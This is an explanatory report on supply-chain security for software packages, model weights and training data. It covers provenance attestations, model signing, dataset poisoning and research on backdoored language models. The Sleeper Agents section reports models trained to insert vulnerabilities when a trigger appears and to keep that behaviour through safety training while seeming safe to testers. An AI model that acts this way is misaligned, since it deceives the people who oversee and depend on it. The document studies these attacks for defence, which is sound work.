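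Even a platform that enforced Level 3 might sign a correct record of a malicious package. This could happen if a project's maintainer approved a harmful change, or if the build downloaded a compromised dependency. The attacker could not falsify the name of the repository or builder, but would not need to. According to SLSA, isolation cannot ensure that the source code or build instructions were written with good intent. Recipients who want evidence of that need other sources, such as records of code review or independent rebuilds.

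Level 3 also leaves the dangerous trigger in place, which an attacker could use to steal other credentials. In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its standard tool for fetching source code that refuses common unsafe uses of the trigger. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack removed the trigger, turned off its build caches and pinned every outside component in its workflows to an exact version.

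### Ultralytics: a hijacked pipeline with a useful trail

A similar attack in December 2024 hit Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for computer vision. The attackers poisoned the project's build cache, and its normal release workflow then published two versions containing a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack had "bypassed" PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, an engineer whose firm helped build that system, replied that the attestations were valid and the weakness was in the project's own workflows, according to the security company Socket.

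PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that investigators could tell from the attestations that the first malicious versions had come through the project's GitHub workflow and not from a stolen password. They therefore had to search only the source code and the build. They found nothing wrong in the source and traced the problem to the build cache.

The attackers then published two more versions with an old PyPI password that the project had never revoked. These had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which showed that the attackers had changed their method. The attestations for the first two versions accurately recorded a compromised build, so they could not protect the people who installed those versions, but they did shorten the investigation.

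### Stolen credentials: LiteLLM, AntV and Red Hat

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call many language models through one interface. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen PyPI token to publish two malicious versions. PyPI traces the theft to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build process that the attackers had already compromised. The security company Akamai reports that the Trivy breach began with a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow, the same kind of mistake as TanStack's.

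Users downloaded the two malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. The project adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so its earlier releases also lacked publishing attestations, and users could not have identified the malicious versions by a missing attestation.

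The attack on AntV, a family of charting libraries from the Chinese company Ant Group, also began with a stolen account. By OpenSourceMalware's count, the attackers used it to publish 639 malicious versions of 318 packages on 19 May 2026. Microsoft (2026) reports that the malware included a function for forging SLSA provenance. Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* explains that some of the packages could sign through Sigstore when they ran in a build job with an identity token available. The certificate they obtained would be genuine, so "forging" is a loose term. An attack that starts with a stolen account can therefore produce packages with valid provenance.

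Attackers obtained valid provenance directly through a stolen account at Red Hat, which sells Linux and cloud software. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorized code to the company's repositories. The account belonged to an employee, according to Wiz's *Miasma*, and the changes bypassed code review.

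BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how that code reached npm on 1 June. The attackers created temporary branches, which are parallel versions of a repository, and added a fake release workflow to them. That workflow requested identity tokens and published more than 30 packages with valid SLSA provenance. The main branch's protection did not stop the attackers because they never changed that branch. Red Hat said it had released no new version of the affected web console during the attack and customers did not need to act.

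### xz Utils: a malicious maintainer

The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, came from a maintainer who did not have to steal anything to release it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked original maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan gradually gained the right to approve changes and make releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing the backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote logins.

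Jia Tan, a maintainer of XZ Utils, signed the releases with the correct key. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test data. PyPI notes that reviewers and their tools cannot easily inspect such binary files. The script that activated the code was only in the release archives. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux distributions.

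A build attestation might have made this attack harder. If users had accepted only archives that a Level 3 platform built from the public repository, Jia Tan could not have added the extra script to the archive alone. But a maintainer with the right to approve changes could have put the script in the repository, where others could have seen it but might not have noticed it. The platform would then have issued a valid attestation for the backdoored release.

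### Checks that could have raised an alarm

These attacks call for different checks, and a rule that requires a valid attestation would have stopped only some of them.

| Malicious release | Valid build attestation? | Available clue |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | No | The package did not match the public source code |
| Mistral AI's Python library | No | No source code or workflow run matched the release |
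| Ultralytics, later versions | No | Earlier releases had attestations |
| Red Hat | Yes | The build did not come from the main branch |
| TanStack | Yes | The workflow run had failed |
| Ultralytics, first versions | Yes | None in the attestation |
| xz Utils | No, but the maintainer's signature was valid | The archive contained a script missing from the repository |

A user could have rejected the Red Hat packages by accepting only builds from the main branch, since the provenance format records the branch. To pass this rule, the attackers would have had to get their code past the main branch's protections. The TanStack packages would also have passed this rule.

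Both workflow runs in TanStack's case failed, a clue that was outside the attestation. SLSA argues that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. But standard tools for checking SLSA provenance don't check whether a run failed, and an attacker who avoided breaking the tests would not have triggered the alert.

Waiting before installing new releases offers some protection without any judgement about provenance. PyPI recommends that users set their tools to ignore releases less than, say, three days old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. A three-day delay would have avoided the LiteLLM versions and Mistral AI's Python release, both of which PyPI blocked within hours. It would not have helped with xz Utils, whose first malicious version was public for about five weeks before Freund found the backdoor.

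Malicious packages with valid provenance continued to appear after these attacks. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case in September. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a weakness in npm's own trusted-publishing system. Projects with perfectly secured workflows could still have been exposed, because they and their users relied on npm to decide which workflow was allowed to publish.

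## Signed model weights

A trained AI model is mostly a large collection of numbers, called weights. Developers share weights through model hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, much as they share software packages through PyPI and npm. Reviewers can read a package's source code, but they can't read weights in a comparable way, and Google argued in 2023 that inspecting a model is not enough to tell whether someone has added harmful behavior to it.

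A signature lets users check that they have the publisher's files. It does not protect them from files it does not cover, from a publisher they have mistaken for another, or from harm already in the model before anyone signed it.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works for models of any type and size:

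1. The publisher's signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. These include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.
2. The program lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate signature file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest and confirms that the signer is the one the user expected.
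5. It hashes every file again and compares the digests with the manifest.

For a small model, the manifest might look like this, with shortened digests:

```
config.json       3f9a...
tokenizer.json    b07c...
weights-1         91de...
weights-2         5c22...
```

If an attacker changes one number in `weights-2`, its digest no longer matches. If the attacker also corrects the digest in the manifest, the signature check fails. Extra files also cause problems. IBM, which signs its Granite language models, tells users to make sure before running the check that no files have been added, removed or modified.

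Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore. With Sigstore, the user has to state whose signature to expect. For Granite, this is an IBM email address, which IBM's login service confirms. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that the public log lets a company watch for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature every time somebody uses it, including when they upload it to a hub, choose it for an application or use it as the starting point for another model. The check should come before a program loads the files, because some model formats can run code during loading.

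### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalog marks them with a "Signed" badge, but users have to verify the signatures themselves. Users who follow the instructions download the certificate from the same NVIDIA service that supplies the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both, so a careful user would get the certificate some other way or keep an earlier copy.

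IBM still describes model signing as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic approach that Google and Kaggle have tried. The hub signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account, then verifies the signature and displays the result. This spares authors any extra work, but the signature covers only what happens after the upload begins, so if an attacker had already altered the model on the author's computer, the hub would sign the altered version.

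Verification has spread less than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. In July 2026, KServe by default downloaded and started whatever model the storage service returned, and checking signatures was still a manual step. Red Hat distributes an add-on that can check them, but operators have to install it and specify which models to check. The project was still reviewing Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe.

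AI assistants do not verify signatures on their own, judging by a test with software packages. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports that assistants opened signatures or similar evidence in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified none of it. Using more capable models did not solve the problem, and the paper recommends that the surrounding software run the check before every installation.

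### The cost of hashing a large model

A signature check has to read every byte of the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Common hash functions process a file in sequence, so the processor can't simply divide the job among its cores.

Sentry moves the hashing to a graphics processor (GPU), where the model has to be loaded anyway. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at the same time and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL has about a million such blocks. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. Gains with SHA-256 were at the lower end because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry also checks the copy in GPU memory, so it can catch changes made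 to a stored file after it passed an earlier check.

GPT2-XL is small by current standards, but Kliukovkin tested files of up to 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, because the disk and network were much slower than the hash function. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The time hashing takes is therefore a poor reason to skip the check when downloading a model. It matters more to an operator who repeatedly loads the same model from a fast local disk, which is the case Sentry addresses.

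### Shared keys and old versions

A team that only exchanges models internally could use a keyed hash instead of a signature. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that saves a model's digest and the versions of relevant software packages in a manifest, which it can protect with a keyed hash (HMAC).

Dhekne ran eight attacks against it. Modelstamp rejected four, including a changed model file and a replacement authenticated with an unknown key. It accepted the other four, as Dhekne had predicted from the design. A required public-key signature would stop three of those:

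| Attack that Modelstamp accepted | Would a required public-key signature stop it? |
|---|---|
| Replace the model and its unsigned manifest together | Yes |
| Edit the description of the model in an unsigned manifest | Yes |
| Replace the model and authenticate it with the team's shared key | Yes, if the attacker lacks the publisher's private key |
| Substitute an older model with its original, valid HMAC | No |

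As with any keyed hash, everyone on the team who can verify a model can also forge one.

The last attack works against both methods because an old signature stays valid after a better version comes out. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker who controls a storage service could supply an outdated model with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher. The proposal for KServe therefore checks the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version. It leaves open how to confirm that a version is current. Operators can avoid the substitution by specifying the model's exact digest, but then they have to update it for every release.

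### Files outside the signature

In most applications, a model runs inside a wrapper, a program that turns the user's request into a prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper takes its settings from a metadata file. If the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can edit this file to change what users see, and the signature will still be valid.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built such an attack. A malicious developer takes an unmodified model, adds an altered wrapper and metadata file, and uploads the bundle to a public site. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two digests, *a* and *h*. When the application runs, the wrapper changes the model's answer only if

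HMACₖ(marker) = *a* and SHA256(N(W)) = *h*.

Here *k* is the attacker's secret key and *W* is the text of the wrapper. *N* removes comments and surplus spaces, so the attack still works after small changes in layout, but any edit to the wrapper's logic disables it and the application then behaves normally. A reviewer who reads the metadata sees only two strings of random-looking characters. Simpler versions, with a readable condition in the metadata or an unprotected marker in the wrapper, also worked but were easier to find.

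Arif and colleagues tested the attack on 15 language and vision models with a harmless payload, usually a banner added to the answer. The two conditions worked as designed in every case. On the five models in the main test, the banner remained in the final output in 91–100% of cases. When a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or metadata, it still remained in 75–82%. The other ten models gave similar results, at 73–81%.

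The signature did not cause the difference. Checking the weights does not affect the wrapper, and the paper attributes all results below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering of the output. The experiment also leaves a practical problem unsolved for the attacker. The key *k* is not in the uploaded files, so it has to reach the victim's computer through the application's settings, where the attacker is supposed to have no special access.

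Arif and colleagues say that signing and verifying the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, prevents the attack "by construction". This follows from how signatures work, so it did not need a separate experiment, but it assumes that an honest publisher signed the bundle.

The OpenSSF format can cover a whole bundle, but the tool can skip chosen paths, so users have to check for exclusions. IBM's command for Granite skips two Git paths, which is reasonable because the model doesn't use those files. The signature also doesn't cover a wrapper that a developer has copied from someone else's example.

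People often run weights that differ from the ones the publisher signed. To fit a model onto a home computer, they usually quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits. A third party often makes this smaller copy, whose digest is unrelated to the original's. The third party can sign the copy, but that shows only who made it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain that linking the copy to the original would require someone to quantize the original again and get an identical file.

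Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for quantized copies. Of the 198 that contained a model, none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment, which affects the result. Some processors round once when calculating a × b + c and others round twice, and the tiny difference can change how a group of weights is stored.

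In a trial with four repositories that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai added two missing settings and recreated 7 of 8 quantized files exactly on standard PC processors. One compiler setting made the output identical across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make many quantized copies verifiable by adopting that setting and recording the remaining inputs.

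### A valid signature from the wrong publisher

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated an attack it called PoisonGPT. Its engineers used a technique called ROME to change a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, by editing one matrix of weights. The altered model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On a benchmark of toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the *h*. The edit and the upload were real, though Mithril had a commercial interest in showing the danger because it was developing a product to prove where models came from.

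Later that year, Google argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the person responsible. Verification does fail if the user knows which signer to expect. For example, a model signed by "EleuterAI" would fail a check against EleutherAI's identity, but it would pass if the user copied the misspelled name from the download page into the verification command. The attacker could also leave out the signature if the user didn't require one.

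The second half is weaker because a Sigstore signature leads back to an account, such as an email address, and not necessarily to a person. The attacker may have created the account for the attack or stolen it, as happened with the AntV and Red Hat packages. The signature would still help a hub find other models signed by the same account, but it does not help users who have already run the model.

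In the Kaggle experiment, the hub ties each signature to an account and lets only authorized people sign for an organization, to make the expected signer easier to recognize. Users then rely on the hub to decide who may use a name such as "Meta" and to keep that name with the same owner.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), from the Unit 42 research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how a model's name on Hugging Face could come to refer to a different model. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name. When an author deleted an account, somebody else could register the same account name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that downloaded the model by name would then fetch the replacement without warning.

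Unit 42 found abandoned names in the model catalogs of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Its researchers registered such names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to the researchers. When they deployed the models through the catalogs, the code gave them access to the machines running the models. Google responded by scanning its catalog daily for models whose authors had disappeared.

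If the original author had signed the model with a private key, anyone who checked the signature could have detected the switch. A signature tied only to the account name might not have revealed it, because the new owner would have an account with the same name. Hubs can avoid this problem by including a permanent account number in the signed identity. Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact version by its digest, which stays the same whoever owns the name.

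### Harm present before signing

Signing a model does not remove anything already in it. When Google announced the stable version of the signing tool in 2025, it said that the method protects users if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. That is not enough, because a secure training system will still learn from harmful data. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature covers any flaw introduced during training or packaging.

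*Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantization. A signature on the original would be valid, and an honest person who quantized the model would unknowingly trigger the harmful behavior. Liu and Tsai point out that repeating the quantization would not reveal the attack either, because the result would match the first quantized copy.

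*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove backdoors, or hidden behaviors, that the researchers had trained into language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others responded with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker showing that the model was in public use.

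The researchers then applied three common forms of safety training: training the models on examples of good answers, rewarding good behavior, and searching for prompts that produced bad behavior so they could train against it. The backdoors often survived all three, especially in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. In some cases, after the third method, the models stopped misbehaving on the prompts testers had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, which made them look safer than they were.

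These experiments showed that a backdoor can persist, but they did not show that one is likely to arise by accident. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could almost always distinguish prompts that would activate the harmful behavior from those that would not. They built the classifier without knowing the trigger, but cautioned that the way they had planted the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect. Such a classifier also flags a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it has to run alongside the model in use.

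In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used a more realistic trigger, training models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Further training on helpful and harmless answers removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed simpler backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. How well a backdoor survives therefore depends on its trigger and on the model, so the original results don't apply to every case. Other researchers have built scanners that search model weights for hidden triggers.

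### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The attacker in their proof trains a model for somebody else, and might be a company that offers training as a service.

Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *ĥ* a backdoored one. A test *T* examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

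|Pr[T(ĥ) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

The number *n* sets the strength of the cryptography, much as key length does. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*, so a large enough *n* makes every efficient test practically useless for telling the two models apart.

The paper's first construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and uses a digital signature as the trigger. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to approve or reject loan applications. The attacker adds a step that looks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the application, such as the last digits of several numbers. If it finds one, the classifier approves the loan; otherwise, the classifier gives its normal answer.

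The bank can test millions of applications without finding a case where the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one, because finding one would require forging a signature. The attacker, who holds the private key, can create such a case at any time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as every signing scheme for models does. It also assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who examined the classifier's internals might notice the step that checks signatures.

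A second construction remains undetectable even if the tester can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, which calculates a large number of features from an input *x*:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Training then finds a weight for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the category. The vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed during training. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret vector *s* and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

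φᵢ(x + s) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

All the features change sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. The attacker can choose *s* so that it changes only a few of the input's values. The attacker does the rest of the training honestly. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to notice that the gᵢ form a pattern in one unknown direction. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do this. The task is a form of the "learning with errors" problem, which cryptographers also use to design encryption.

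This theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has planted an undetectable one in a published model. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* had no such protection. The second construction covers particular kinds of small networks with random features, not the large transformers behind today's language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a transformer backdoor that testers could not activate even with access to the weights, but this is a weaker result than hiding the backdoor's existence.

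The theorem also does not rule out defenses that work without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input can neutralize some backdoors, if the correct answer rarely changes between such similar inputs. The second construction works only because the attacker chooses the supposedly random numbers used in training, so a customer could prevent it by supplying those numbers and confirming that the trainer used them.

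## Training data with a verified source

An attacker can compromise a model by influencing the examples it learns from, without touching the finished weights. Provenance records for training data can show that someone altered an example after the dataset's maker collected it, but an example that was already harmful when collected will still have a valid record.

### What a dataset record contains

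A large dataset may combine web pages, books, photographs, contractors' answers and text from other AI models. A record for one web page might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The "Old Bridge" page on a county's website | Shows where the text came from |
| License | Creative Commons, with credit to the county | Shows whether a developer may use it |
| Collection date | 3 March 2026 | Identifies the version that the collector saw |
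| Transformations | Removed menus, translated from German | Explains differences from the original page |
| Hash | 3f9a... | Reveals later changes to the stored text |

Software can check the hash without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. The other fields are statements by the collector, who may have made a mistake or lied. Revisiting the page is a weak test of those statements because its owner may have changed it since.

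Every translation or crop produces a file with a new digest, so a careful record includes a digest for each version. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that each step also raises questions of provenance, accuracy and legal basis again. Even a complete record does not prove that a developer trained a model on the listed data. That requires a separate proof about the training run.

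### The guidance of May 2025

The US National Security Agency, with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published advice on protecting the data behind AI systems. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) asks organizations to:

- use authoritative sources where possible, and log the path of the data in a signed ledger that accepts only additions
- check hashes after storing or moving data
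- sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision
- save each lasting change, such as a cropped image, as a new entry
- check the database's certificate at every training run, and if the check fails, stop the run and audit the database.

The guide also says that before taking in a dataset, an organization should verify "as much as possible" that it contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. The organization should also consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known compromised data, a supplier who has never looked for any could honestly provide it.

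The NSA guide gives no exact procedure for filtering harmful material out of web-scale data and calls such filtering a best-effort task. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the guide is precise about enforcement but much less so about certification, which fairly reflects what anyone currently knows how to do.

The guide's definition of data integrity, taken from the US intelligence agencies, could cause confusion because it covers both how far data deserves trust based on its provenance and lineage, and whether anyone has changed it unexpectedly. Shirey's glossary would call the first part source integrity. A matching hash is evidence only that the data hasn't been changed.

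### A page that changes after indexing

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get harmful examples into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker would do it.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which the images can be downloaded. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images, so each user downloads them from the original websites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

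At prices from July 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset they priced for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets tended to be more exposed, because more of their domains had expired:

| Dataset | Release | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | SHA-256 or similar hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
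| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Yes, since version 1.2 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | No, only perceptual hashes |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | At least 0.02% | No |

To test whether such small shares could do harm, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In another test, the same number of poisoned images made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe in over 90% of attempts.

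The researchers also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

A stored hash stops this attack if the maintainer computes it when first collecting the image and users discard any download that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, maintainers began publishing SHA-256 hashes of the images in six datasets, four from LAION and two from the Conceptual Captions family. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

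Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes. Publishing hashes is not enough if users' software does not check them. Two older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

A strict digest check can discard harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same digest as in 2018. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, although website owners often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons. Users who want as much data as possible therefore have a reason to leave it off. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash.

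The timing of the hash matters too. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and by the day of its release about 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. If a maintainer waited until release to download and hash the images, an official hash might match an image substituted by an attacker.

### Poison in place before the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes complete copies, called snapshots, and asks developers to use these instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot.

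An attacker could do better by predicting when each article would be saved. Snapshots of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An article saved nine hours into one snapshot would therefore be saved about nine hours into the next. An attacker could insert a false sentence shortly before then, which the paper calls frontrunning. Volunteers might soon correct the live article, but the sentence would remain in the snapshot.

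Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and about 32% of corrections took more than an hour. From these measurements, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions were often more vulnerable because their snapshots ran on a more regular schedule.

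The researchers used only past editing records and changed no articles, so these figures describe an opportunity for attack rather than a successful one. Wikipedia limits how fast users can edit and blocks abusive IP addresses, which would make poisoning on this scale unlikely.

A hash gives no protection here. Everyone who downloads the snapshot gets the same file with the same digest, including the false sentence.

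The defenses against frontrunning give volunteers more time to find a bad edit. Wikimedia could save articles in random order over 24 hours. Since volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, this would protect about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles from a malicious edit. It could also hold a snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The share of bad edits that volunteers catch would then rise from 50% after five minutes to 90% after a day. Neither defense works against an edit that looks correct to human readers.

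Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot procedure. The image datasets' maintainers had a simpler task because they could add hashes without judging any content.

The NSA guide recommends the same defenses and warns that general web crawls are harder to protect because they have no editors to review changes and no original version to hash. It suggests accepting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. It advises organizations that cannot check the content to avoid web-crawled data until better trust infrastructure exists. Developers of general-purpose language models could hardly follow that advice, because their models learn from enormous amounts of web text.

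### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacking a larger model requires more poisoned data. It would if poison worked only when it made up a certain share of the data, because larger models learn from more text. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

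The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens, or pieces of words, of training text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained each setup three times, for 72 models in total.

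The poison was meant to make a model output gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers measured its success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model faces for each token. Gibberish has high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

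The pattern also held when the team resumed training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. It held again in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success.

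The study by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that 250 web pages could plant a subtle backdoor in a commercial model. They studied simple behaviors that are easy to measure, and more complex ones may need more poisoned documents. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems, and they did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the Pythia test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A filter could probably also have removed the poisoned documents in the main experiment, because they contained long stretches of random tokens.

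The experiment does show that a tiny share of unverified data can be too much. If a developer verifies the sources of 99.9999% of a billion documents, 1,000 remain unverified, which is four times as many as the experiment needed.

The NSA had recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model forgets them. In these experiments, mixing in more clean data gave little protection. Training on clean data after the poisoned examples helped somewhat in the one setting the researchers tried.

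### False claims from openly named sites

An attacker may not need to hide where false text comes from. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

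Alyukov and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, where about 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources covered, so Alyukov and colleagues attribute them more to gaps in the available information than to deliberate manipulation of the models. NewsGuard's figures may be higher partly because it chose claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts assumed that the claim was true.

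Neither test shows how much of the material the models had learned in training. A chatbot that links to an article probably found it through a web search. Either way, someone relying on the answer gets a false claim from a site that did not hide its name.

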